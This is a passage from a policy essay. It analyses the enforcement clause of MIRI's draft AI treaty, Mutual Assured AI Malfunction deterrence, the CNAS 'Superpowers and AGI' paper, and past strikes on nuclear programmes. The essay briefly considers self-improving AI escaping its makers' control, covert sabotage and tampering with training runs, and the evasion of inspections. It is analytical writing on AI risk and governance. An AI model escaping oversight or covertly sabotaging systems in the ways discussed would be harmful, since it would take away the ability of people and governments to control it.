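Article XII then lists trade and economic sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. In their notes on withdrawal, the drafters concede that sanctions did not make North Korea give up its nuclear programme.

### The conditions on force

Article XII allows force only as a last resort, and requires credible evidence, necessity and proportionality. A member may skip sanctions and similar steps only in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and may not use force as a pretext for "territorial acquisition, regime change, resource extraction, or broader military objectives".

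It must also publish a statement, when the operation starts or as soon as security allows, that explains the operation's purpose, identifies its targets and sets out what would end it. It must stop the operation once inspectors certify that the forbidden work has stopped, once the owner has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips, or once it decides for itself that the threat has passed.

The drafters accept that a treaty could leave all this unsaid, as similar agreements often do. They spell it out because "this deterrence regime is core to the effectiveness of the treaty", and they think deterrence works better when everyone can see the consequences. Writing it down also let them add limits against misuse. They partly want to deter any government that sincerely believes superintelligence would be good for it. Such a government might hold back if it expected to lose its data centre,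 even though a shared fear of extinction wouldn't restrain it.

The conditions set no minimum size. Article II makes this worse, because unauthorised development that exceeds the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A small group may legally own 16 chips without registering them. If it ran them for slightly more than two years, it would use a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, and under Article II it would be assumed to be trying to build a superintelligence.

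The necessity requirement should rule out an airstrike there, since the police would have had two years to intervene. Force could be necessary only if milder measures would take longer than the time left before real danger. Sanctions would have under four months to work before a site with 100,000 chips reached 10²⁷ FLOP, but three decades if the site had 1,000 chips. On these figures, a case for bombing could arise only at very large sites whose owners had refused inspection. Such sites take long enough to build that other governments could object before anyone switched them on.

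A defender of the drafts can reply that 10²⁷ is arbitrary and that nobody can rule out a far lower danger level. That uncertainty is a better reason for a low limit on training than for a low threshold for bombing, because too low a limit blocks some useful research, while too low a threshold kills people over a model that was never dangerous. Negotiators could write a second, higher figure into Article XII, below which members might sabotage or seize chips but not bomb them. However, cheats would then know from the published figure how far they could go.

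### A treaty without the clause

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) leaves out force. Like MIRI's draft, it prohibits systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, but it counts 32-bit operations, so the two limits aren't quite equal. It starts regulation at 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's figure. It is also much stricter in banning the possession and use of models above the limit, not only the training of new ones.

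Miotti's treaty has gentler enforcement. Each government must show in regular tests that it can halt a dangerous training run, and must report suspected cases to the Security Council. Members settle disputes by negotiation "or by other peaceful means". Nothing in the first twelve articles gives a member advance permission to attack anyone. The Security Council can order military measures under the UN Charter, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, so the treaty would have little power over the countries most able to build a superintelligence, or over a smaller state that one of the five supports.

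### One violation, inside the treaty and outside it

Suppose a mid-sized member state keeps 10,000 H100s off its register and installs them in a disused aluminium smelter, where their 7-megawatt power draw attracts no attention. A cooling engineer reports the hidden chips. Sales records show a large delivery that matches no declared site, and another member demands an explanation.

The government takes its full five days to answer. In that time the chips could perform about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, over four times the prohibited amount and roughly what it took to train DeepSeek's R1 model. The violation is now flagrant, but models trained with that much computation already exist. The council votes for an inspection, and inspectors are in the building a day later. If the government stops the run, the matter ends with confiscated hardware and closer monitoring.

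If the government refuses, members can cut off its supply of chips, freeze assets and impose sanctions. The site is still about three years from 10²⁷ FLOP, so they have time to see whether the pressure works. The obvious next step would be sabotage through computer networks, which might damage the chips without harming the staff. An airstrike would come only if all this failed, and the government would already have promised not to retaliate.

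If the same smelter were in a country that never joined, there would be no register to compare with the sales records and no resident inspectors. Article XI covers disputes between members, so neither side would have to answer the other within five days. The council could ask for information and propose an inspection, but the government would have no duty to let inspectors in. Members would already be refusing to sell the country AI chips, so they couldn't use that as a new threat. They would still have diplomacy, sanctions and the Security Council, followed by Protective Actions against a state that never promised not to retaliate. Whether such a strike would be legal is a separate and harder question.

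Article I requires members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against development in states outside the treaty. MIRI's summary notes that this doesn't oblige them to enforce the ban against those states. A member bordering one could decline to take part while others sent aircraft. But if it closed its airspace to those aircraft, the others might accuse it of impeding a reasonable measure, and the drafts don't define "reasonable".

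A government outside the treaty therefore faces fewer steps before force is used than a member does, although it has agreed to less. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits international inspectors under an arrangement that includes the United States, and the drafters suggest something similar for Taiwan under an AI treaty. If members offered the same to any government that can't or won't sign, that government could prove, without joining, that it was staying within the treaty's limits.

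### Hidden sites and better algorithms

Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 in one place would draw 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and the transmission lines would be visible to satellites. Chips in scattered clusters would be harder to find, but training on them would be slow unless somebody learned to train large models efficiently across distant sites, which is why the drafts ban research into that. In 2025, Scher and colleagues doubted that any large secret state facility existed, but they expected that governments might build some once they grasped what was at stake, so their answer to the problem of hidden sites gets weaker with delay.

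Better algorithms are harder to control. They steadily lower the computation needed each year, and sometimes they lower it suddenly. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors can check that monitored runs use only approved methods, but the drafters admit that inspectors would struggle to notice a few researchers exploring a new approach on ordinary computers.

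Some critics think the plan is too lenient, because a country that kept its chips could abandon the treaty and race ahead. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a country that wanted to break the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep both so that people can go on using existing AI, and they rely on inspectors and firm political will to offset the added risk.

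The worst case for the scheme is that someone has already trained a dangerous model, because limits on training do nothing about a model that can help design its successor just by running. In August 2025 the drafters judged that existing models did not obviously have that ability, but there has been more than a year of progress since then. They also warned that checking how people use models gets harder as the models improve, and might become impossible.

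### Proving that nothing is there

Inspectors can prove that a secret training run exists by finding it, but finding nothing doesn't prove there isn't one, because they may have looked in the wrong building. Daley (2026) describes in *Proving the Negative* how this problem defeated an earlier negotiation. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each inspection was also a chance to spy. The talks failed, and the treaty that followed didn't cover underground tests.

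The 20 challenge inspections a year in MIRI's drafts look ambitious given that history. Daley argues that with AI, the problems make each other worse. More access gives more assurance but exposes more secrets, and restrictions that protect those secrets leave doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand still more access.

In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors might have less physical access to sensitive facilities, with more automated checks instead, to reassure armies and intelligence agencies. But a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project in those facilities. Automated checks may one day make up for the reduced access, but the drafters say that current chips aren't secure enough to make those checks reliable.

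Daley considers a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let monitors observe them, without limiting them. He thinks this is plausible if neither side expects a small lead to last. If a lead in AI might become permanent, the country ahead has little reason to declare its runs. MIRI argues that whoever won such a race would die along with everyone else. Verification would be much easier to negotiate, but only if both governments believed this.

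### When the suspect has a veto

The two-member council is better at enforcing the agreement against other countries than against its own members. Either the United States or China could block a challenge inspection of its own sites. Since the council acts by consensus, each could presumably also block a finding that it had broken the agreement, or that a strike it had carried out was disproportionate. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by having both countries verify compliance independently with their own intelligence services, and by giving both everything the technical body collects. Each could then find out whether the other had complied without needing its vote. But there would still be no joint remedy, so a country that found a violation by the other could only bargain, withdraw or take a Protective Action alone against a nuclear power.

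The 15-seat council removes that obstacle on paper, since a majority could vote to inspect an American or Chinese site over its owner's objection. But the United States and China, whose membership matters most, have the least reason to accept such a rule and may never join a council that has it. They might join one that couldn't rule against them. The notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft acknowledge that states may not want to give an international body this much authority, and offer a narrow bilateral treaty as an alternative.

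### Where diplomacy stands

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, and they sketched a slower route. It starts with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. This would build on a 2024 understanding between the two countries that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons. The next steps are secure channels between officials, yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of major training runs. The two sides would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after these steps.

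The United States and China have now taken an early step. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange is due by November. On MIRI's route, advance notice of training runs would be a natural subject for that exchange, and anything like Article XII is still two stages away.

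## How would states stop a rival's AI project without a treaty?

No AI treaty is in force, and talks between Washington and Beijing have barely begun. A government that feared a rival's AI project today would have to deal with it alone. The best-known account of what it might do is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, a training-data supplier, at the time.

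MAIM is both a forecast and a proposal. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by the policy researcher Oscar Delaney, sets out the forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, so they will stop the rival by force, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres and their power supply. The proposal is that governments should make such threats openly and in stages, and give each other ways to show they have nothing to hide. A critic can accept the forecast and still think the proposal would make things worse.

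### Why a rival might not wait

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered the paper's critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). They begin by arguing that if only one state had a superintelligence, its superhuman AI scientists could invent weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, and might find a way around a rival's nuclear deterrent. They add that a promise to use the system peacefully wouldn't do much to reassure rivals. Russia, for example, would take no comfort from such a promise by the United States.

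They think a country would most probably reach that position through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. A recursion might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. Because people would supervise very little of the work, it might also produce a system that its makers couldn't control, which would threaten the country's allies as well as its enemies.

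Other governments could interfere with a rival's AI project, at least for now. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories remarkably lax, and think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Better protection would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on research.

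The original paper describes a ladder of escalating responses. It starts with espionage, because a government has to know what its rival is building. Next comes covert sabotage, which makes a training run fail or produce worse results than expected without anyone admitting responsibility, and then cyberattacks too damaging to pass for accidents. Physical strikes on data centres are near the top.

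Most of the proposal is about keeping states on the lower rungs. They would tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular steps, so nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build data centres far from cities, so a strike would kill fewer people. Inspections, partly carried out by AI to protect secrets, would let a country show that it wasn't running a recursion. States would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals took it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

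### Disabling a project instead of retaliating

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side would have enough weapons left after a first attack to destroy the attacker. MAD relies on the threat of retaliation, and if it works nobody fires. Under MAIM, a state disables a rival's project before it succeeds, because afterwards would be too late. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By the definitions used here, disabling an AI project would usually be preventive, because a half-finished project is not an imminent attack.

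Delaney and Peter Wildeford, another policy researcher, objected that retaliation under MAIM would be less reliable than under MAD, and that victims would struggle to tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that neither problem matters, because the prospect of losing its project can deter a government even if it would never learn who attacked.

The difference from MAD also gives a rival less reason to give in. A country that starts a nuclear war can expect to lose its cities, whereas one that ignores a MAIM threat loses an AI project that it would also have lost by giving in. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues therefore doubt that even a credible threat would stop a determined rival. David Abecassis, co-author of the MIRI draft, makes a similar objection.

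A threat merely to disable a project can deter a government, but only if the sabotage is very reliable. An added penalty for failure lowers the reliability needed. As an invented example, suppose a government values winning the race at 100 units, still has to spend 5 units to finish its project, and has a chance s of succeeding. If it would lose only the project to sabotage, it gains by carrying on whenever 100s > 5, so its rivals would have to push its chance of success below 5% to make it stop. If failure also brings a penalty of 20 units, such as sanctions, it gains by carrying on only if 100s > 5 + 20(1 − s), which requires a chance of success above about 21%.

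Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would still be useful against a government that ignored its rivals' threats. They say such a government would have to divert money into protection, and might choose slower and safer research methods if its rivals tied their threats to a recursion. If it ignored each warning, its rivals would at least learn what kind of government they faced. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would continue under these conditions. They may be right about a government that only wants an advantage, but a government that believes its rival is about to gain total power over it has much more to lose by stopping, and MAIM's premises encourage that belief.

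### Would the winner really dominate?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, and question whether either could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, could make a gap of months decisive. They say the heads of leading AI companies expect something like this, and argue that no state can base its security on the hope that those executives are wrong.

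Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is more sceptical. It argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost compared with other means, and that this might sometimes be unworkable. AGI is less capable than superintelligence, so Stokes's argument and the case for MAIM could both be right. But governments would have to decide whether to strike before they knew which kind of system their rival was about to get.

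A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that the most important question is whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence, for instance by letting one nuclear power disable another's arsenal, rather than who builds it first. If enough of a country's missiles would survive an attack, it could still deter an invasion even if it fell badly behind in AI, so it would have little reason to risk a nuclear war over a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja say only that a superintelligence "might" undermine nuclear deterrence. Even a small chance of that could frighten a government into sabotage, but it is a weaker reason to bomb a nuclear power, because doing so also risks national destruction.

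Critics also doubt that governments will see any of this in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake. Stokes's paper gives them some support, since it shows that at least one Washington think tank is working through the options. It also reports that AGI is moving up Beijing's priorities but is not yet the guiding aim of China's AI community, and may never be. MAIM's predictions about how states will behave apply only once those states take superintelligence seriously, because a government that doesn't expect it has no reason to attack anyone over it.

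### Seeing what a rival is doing

A satellite can show that a data centre is large and hot, but not whether its operator is using the chips to answer customers' questions or to design a new AI. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic of MAIM, argues that governments would struggle to observe a rival's progress and that a sudden jump in capability could catch them off guard. Rehman and his colleagues worry that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence.

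Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these things raise the odds of conflict, but say they come with any race to superintelligence. MAIM's inspections are meant to reduce them. This reply is fair about the race itself, but a government that has publicly promised to sabotage a certain kind of project is under more pressure to act on a doubtful report than one that has made no such promise. Inspections would help, but they need the rival's consent, and without it a state has to rely on its spies.

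Stokes divides the future into phases, from both countries pursuing AGI to both having it, but warns that the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. He recommends that the United States find a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. The United States would need this tracking for diplomacy as much as for sabotage.

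### Where the line would be

Several critics say that MAIM has no red lines, meaning clear thresholds that would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja draw one at the point where a huge fleet of AI systems engineers the next generation with full autonomy. Abecassis objects that this process might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years, and that if it proved too fast, inspections would allow states to enforce earlier red lines with more room for error.

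They also argue that deterrence can work without precise thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The exact threshold is not public, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave.

These examples support MAIM less than they seem to. Everyone would know if the power went out across the eastern United States. Whether a recursion is under way depends on how much work people still do inside a laboratory, and a company in which humans approve each experiment but AI does the rest could claim to be on either side of the line. "Reasonable" works in law partly because a court eventually decides what it means in a particular case. Under MAIM, the country with the most to fear decides where the line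 is, and its rival finds out when its project is sabotaged.

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threat to sabotage a rival when it reaches "AGI" would be too vague to shape anyone's expectations. That counts against any plan to stop China from developing AGI that doesn't first define AGI.

### Hiding, hardening and spreading out

A government that expects sabotage can guard its data centres better, build spares, or divide the work among many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think these measures would be slow and expensive in the near term. They also regard drastic hardening as an escalation, which is why states are supposed to refrain from it under MAIM.

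That request conflicts with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. A laboratory needs locks, background checks and security software to prevent criminals from stealing a model, and these also hinder foreign intelligence services. Companies would have to be secure against criminals yet remain vulnerable to the Chinese or American state. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether a company had improved its security to stop thieves or to prepare for a bid for dominance.

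In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose preparing for a rival's AGI instead of stopping it. They attribute the danger of a race largely to the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They would make the AI ecosystem more resilient, which they hope would deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Their model is the Cold War, which became more stable when each side's ability to survive a first attack gave the other less reason to launch one. If countries could likewise withstand the arrival of a rival's AGI, none would need to rush to strike. But the plan does not slow research, so it does nothing about a superintelligence that escapes everyone's control.

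### How much time sabotage would buy

Destroyed chips would take time to replace, but researchers would keep what they had learned from using them. In one rough quantitative model, even extensive attacks on American or Chinese AI hardware cause a delay of one to five years. A government could recover some of the loss by nationalising the surviving chips and devoting them to a single project.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would hold off the most destabilising AI projects for some years, though they don't claim it would last. The delay is meant to give states time to move to a more stable arrangement that they can verify. A two-year delay would be very useful if governments used it to negotiate inspections, but if the attacked state rebuilt underground in that time, the attacker would face the same problem again, with a better-protected target and an angrier opponent.

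Covert sabotage has advantages over an open strike. It may kill nobody, and the victim can blame a technical fault and avoid public pressure to retaliate. The attacking state can also stop after one operation and see how its rival responds.

Secrecy makes it harder to use sabotage as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could use early acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it had crossed a line when talking had failed. But the warning works only if the rival knows that somebody attacked it and why, so their claim that attribution doesn't matter holds only for the damage done. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so a nervous government might mistake its own engineers' error for an attack and retaliate against a country that had done nothing. And if saboteurs tampered with a model without destroying it, its developers might use it without knowing about the faults.

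### Whether the threat would bring on a war

Rehman and his colleagues call threats to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits the rival's bid for dominance. They argue that a state threatening sabotage is trying to keep some balance of power, and that such a threat can be a proportionate response to a rival seeking total control. They expect international norms to move toward this view once officials understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to most people in 1930.

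Whether sabotage is justified depends largely on the rival's aims. A country may train a powerful model because it wants total control, because it wants better medicine and a stronger economy, or because it fears falling behind, and the hardware looks much the same in each case. A norm that let frightened states sabotage one another's laboratories would also excuse a state that had misread the evidence, and it would permit sabotage of American laboratories as well as Chinese ones.

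Fear of sabotage could also speed up the race. A government that expects an attack next year has a reason to finish this year, or to move its most important work where its rivals can't see it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer such objections by saying that the alternative is worse. Without declared escalation ladders and inspections, they argue, rational states would escalate anyway, and a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

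This is the strongest part of the case for MAIM, because its critics rarely show that an unmanaged race would be calmer. It supports declared escalation ladders, remote sites and inspections much better than it supports threats of sabotage. Governments could adopt most of those other measures without making such threats.

### What the CNAS paper recommends

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wanted the United States to bomb China's data centres, or to consider doing so. They were describing *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August.

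None of the paper's nine recommendations calls for strikes. The closest is a "scenario exercise" in which officials would work through what might lead Washington to act against a Chinese AGI project and what it could do. Stokes also wants Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and to open diplomatic channels on AI with China and allies. The United States announced such a channel with China in late September.

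Stokes discusses force in the body of the paper. He considers infiltration and cyberattacks first. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, he thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as calling missile and bomb attacks the "final option", the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate.

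TechRadar's headline therefore presents an option that Stokes ranks last as his advice. The article also says that the United States "should" try to sabotage the leading state's systems, while Wilkins, quoting the same passage, writes "could". Neither verb is inside the quotation marks, but "could" fits the paper better because Stokes is proposing an exercise. Stokes makes no judgement about whether or when AGI will arrive. To think through what would follow, he assumes that it is near or already here, but both outlets report that he thinks it is inevitable.

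The headlines had some basis, because Stokes wants the government to examine whether military action is feasible, including preventive strikes before China has an AGI. At an online event on 3 September, he said that agencies such as the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. This kind of planning may persuade officials that a strike would be a disaster, but it also produces plans and target lists that make a strike easier to order in a crisis.

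William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, said that striking Chinese data centres over what they might do in future would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a war between nuclear powers. TechRadar asked whether China would be entitled to bomb American data centres for the same reason, and how anyone would verify that China had AGI.

In *Military strikes on China's data centers*, China's state-run Global Times called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that ideas from CNAS, whose founders include the former White House official Kurt Campbell, could become official policy. It also treated Stokes's remark about working backwards "from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy all along. Stokes was comparing today's officials to earlier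 ones who had to learn how nuclear weapons worked before they could make policy on them.

The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) covered the paper under the headline *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), or "'Utterly reckless': US think tank proposes attacking Chinese data centres". The article's summary more accurately describes the paper as discussing an attack. Guancha objects that Stokes treats a hypothetical technology as a reason to attack Chinese civilian infrastructure, and so pushes technological competition towards a shooting war.

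These reactions show how a threat of this kind can be distorted as it spreads, though they don't reveal what either government would do. Stokes wrote about an exercise and a last resort, and within days readers in both countries were hearing about a proposal to bomb China. MAIM depends on states understanding exactly what their rivals threaten and under what conditions, so even a carefully staged threat would have to stay clear as others retold it.

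### Rules, judges and limits

Force under MAIM and force under a treaty can look identical. Either can begin with a warning and end with a damaged data centre, and the target can usually avoid it by stopping its project. They differ in who makes the rule and who must follow it. The table compares MAIM without any agreement, the more cooperative version that Hendrycks and Khoja hope for, and the MIRI draft treaty.

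| | MAIM with no agreement | MAIM with agreed inspections | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who draws the line? | Each state for itself | Rivals, through continuing talks | The parties, in a published text |
| Who decides that someone has crossed it? | The state that fears the project | Each state, with evidence from inspections | Any party may act; a council reviews the action |
| What restrains the enforcer? | Fear of its rivals | Fear of its rivals, and whatever they have agreed | Written conditions, and fear of its rivals |
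| May the enforcer pursue superintelligence? | Yes, if nobody can stop it | Only as far as the agreement allows | No |

MAIM restrains both the United States and China only if each can wreck the other's project. Each then has to limit its own research or risk losing it, although neither has promised anything. If only one can wreck the other's project, MAIM restrains the weaker country and leaves the stronger one free to build a superintelligence. A country with no AI industry and no significant cyber forces has no protection under MAIM, even though a loss of control would kill its people too.

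Stokes's scenario resembles treaty enforcement less than MAIM does. He asks how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, while recommending that America balance its own near- and long-term bets on AI. China could comply with every American demand and still face an American AGI. The MIRI draft has weaknesses too. It allows force against countries that never signed, and its two-member council can't easily judge its own members. But an American president who enforced it against China would have to keep American laboratories within the same limits.

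### From threats to agreements

Hendrycks and Khoja think threats come first and agreements grow out of them. They argue that wary rivals won't accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect cheating and respond to it. States also won't hurry to build inspection systems without a strong reason, and the danger of sabotage would give them one, since a country that wants its data centres left alone has an interest in proving that they are harmless. States would rely on espionage and sabotage at first, and inspections could gradually replace much of this. The most basic form of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs no treaty, but they say the more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

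MIRI's staff start with a treaty that includes the threat of force, although they too expect that states may attack foreign AI projects if there is no treaty. Their draft sets a deliberately low limit on training compute, so inspectors could raise the alarm long before a recursion. This also addresses Abecassis's objection that a recursion might be over before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja leave room for early limits of this kind, so the two camps are closer on this point than their arguments suggest.

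MAIM and MIRI still differ on what the threat should prevent. MAIM is chiefly aimed at a state that tries to gain superintelligence alone, and rivals that watched each other closely could keep improving their AI side by side. MIRI would object even if every great power reached superintelligence on the same day, because its staff expect the systems to kill everyone regardless of who built them. A government that mainly fears its rivals may therefore settle for a balance in which nobody gets too far ahead. One that shares MIRI's fear would have to ask its rivals to stop and then stop its own researchers too, even if they were about to reach superintelligence first.

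## What happened when states attacked weapons programmes and data centres?

No government has openly attacked a data centre to stop an AI project. The closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes since 1942, many of which aimed to stop a bomb that did not exist yet. In March 2026 Iranian drones also hit commercial data centres in the Gulf, which at least shows how an attack on a data centre affects the people who depend on it.

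### Osirak and the programme that followed

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor that became known as Osirak. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But Israel believed Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it before it started operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*. Many governments condemned the raid, but Bill Clinton and other American politicians later praised it, and Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed it had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years.

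In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), Reiter doubts that the attack on the Osiraq reactor delayed Iraq's nuclear programme much. Iraq expected the reactor to yield about 2 kilograms of plutonium a year, while France estimated 4 and Israel 8. Even the most advanced bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, so on these estimates Iraq would have needed between eight months and two and a half years to make enough for one bomb if nobody interfered. But French technicians worked at the site every day, and to make that much plutonium in secret, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. France also supplied the fuel and could have stopped supplying it.

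After the raid on Osirak, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from prison and set him to work on a secret bomb. Reiter reports that the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Others put the growth lower, at about tenfold. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, saying, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the new work went on elsewhere.

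Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on several new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Reiter writes that in 1979, before the raid, Saddam had already given the order to build one. Both accounts can be right if Saddam wanted a bomb before the raid but had not yet organised a serious effort to get it.

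Jeremy Tamsett has made the best case for the raid. He argues that Iraq had no bomb by 1991 because losing the reactor made it switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which its engineers could not master. Reiter answers that Tamsett greatly overestimates how much plutonium the reactor could have produced, and that other unsolved problems, such as the explosives that set off a bomb, would have kept Iraq from building one by 1991 even with the reactor. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge (a machine for enriching uranium) and plans for a thousand more. Jafar expected enough material for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

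The slower route may well have delayed Iraq by years. But that matters only if Iraq could have taken the plutonium route, and with French technicians in the building it probably couldn't. Scott Silverstone, a political scientist at West Point, calls this kind of outcome the preventive war paradox, in which an attack succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less safe in the long run (Modern War Institute, *Operation Opera Redux*).

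### How much delay does bombing buy?

Israel's second raid of this kind went better. In September 2007 its aircraft bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. President Bush had turned down an Israeli request that America bomb it, because he expected a severe reaction if America attacked a sovereign country without warning. But Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that few leaders condemned Israel. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more. There is no confirmed death toll, and no public evidence that Syria rebuilt the reactor.

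Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They separated peacetime strikes from wartime raids and assessed whether each attack had delayed the target's progress toward a bomb. The peacetime strikes caused modest delays. The wartime raids did worse because they often missed, or because the attackers didn't know where the important sites were. When the Allies bombed a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in November 1943, they set back production by a few months. In the 1991 Gulf War, many American bombs missed Iraq's nuclear plants, and some plants escaped because the United States didn't know they existed.

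These results rest on very few cases. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. Governments also presumably attack when they expect to succeed, so past strikes may make bombing look more effective than it would have been in the cases where governments held back.

According to Fuhrmann and Kreps, Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria worked as well as they did because each country had concentrated its work at one site and depended on foreign suppliers who might refuse to help again. France, for example, declined to rebuild Osirak. A country with many sites and its own experts would recover faster.

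Their companion study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were willing to accept substantial harm to themselves if they thought the other country might use the bomb or behave aggressively once it had one. This challenged other scholars' argument that fear of retaliation or international condemnation holds attackers back. A government that believed a rival's superintelligence would end its independence or kill everyone would have an even stronger motive to attack.

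Kreps and Fuhrmann also noticed that the strikes that caused delay came well before any threat was imminent, when international law gives an attacker the least support. The same problem would arise with AI. A strike on a half-built data centre would destroy more of the project, because less of it would have leaked or been copied, but at that stage the attacker would have the least proof that the project was dangerous.

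### Inspectors in Iraq, and the war of 2003

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and to admit inspectors. The inspectors found and dismantled the secret nuclear programme, which American bombers had only partly hit. They did more to end Iraq's attempt to build a bomb than either Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor or the 1991 air campaign.

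The inspections in Iraq were still backed by force. Iraq had just lost a war and was under severe sanctions. On 17 January 1993 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections, and Fuhrmann judges that this significantly curtailed one of its methods of enriching uranium. Of these strikes, this one is the most like treaty enforcement, because Iraq had accepted the inspections as a term of the ceasefire, knew the rule, and could have avoided the attack by obeying it. But Iraq had accepted under duress, whereas governments would presumably join an AI treaty voluntarily.

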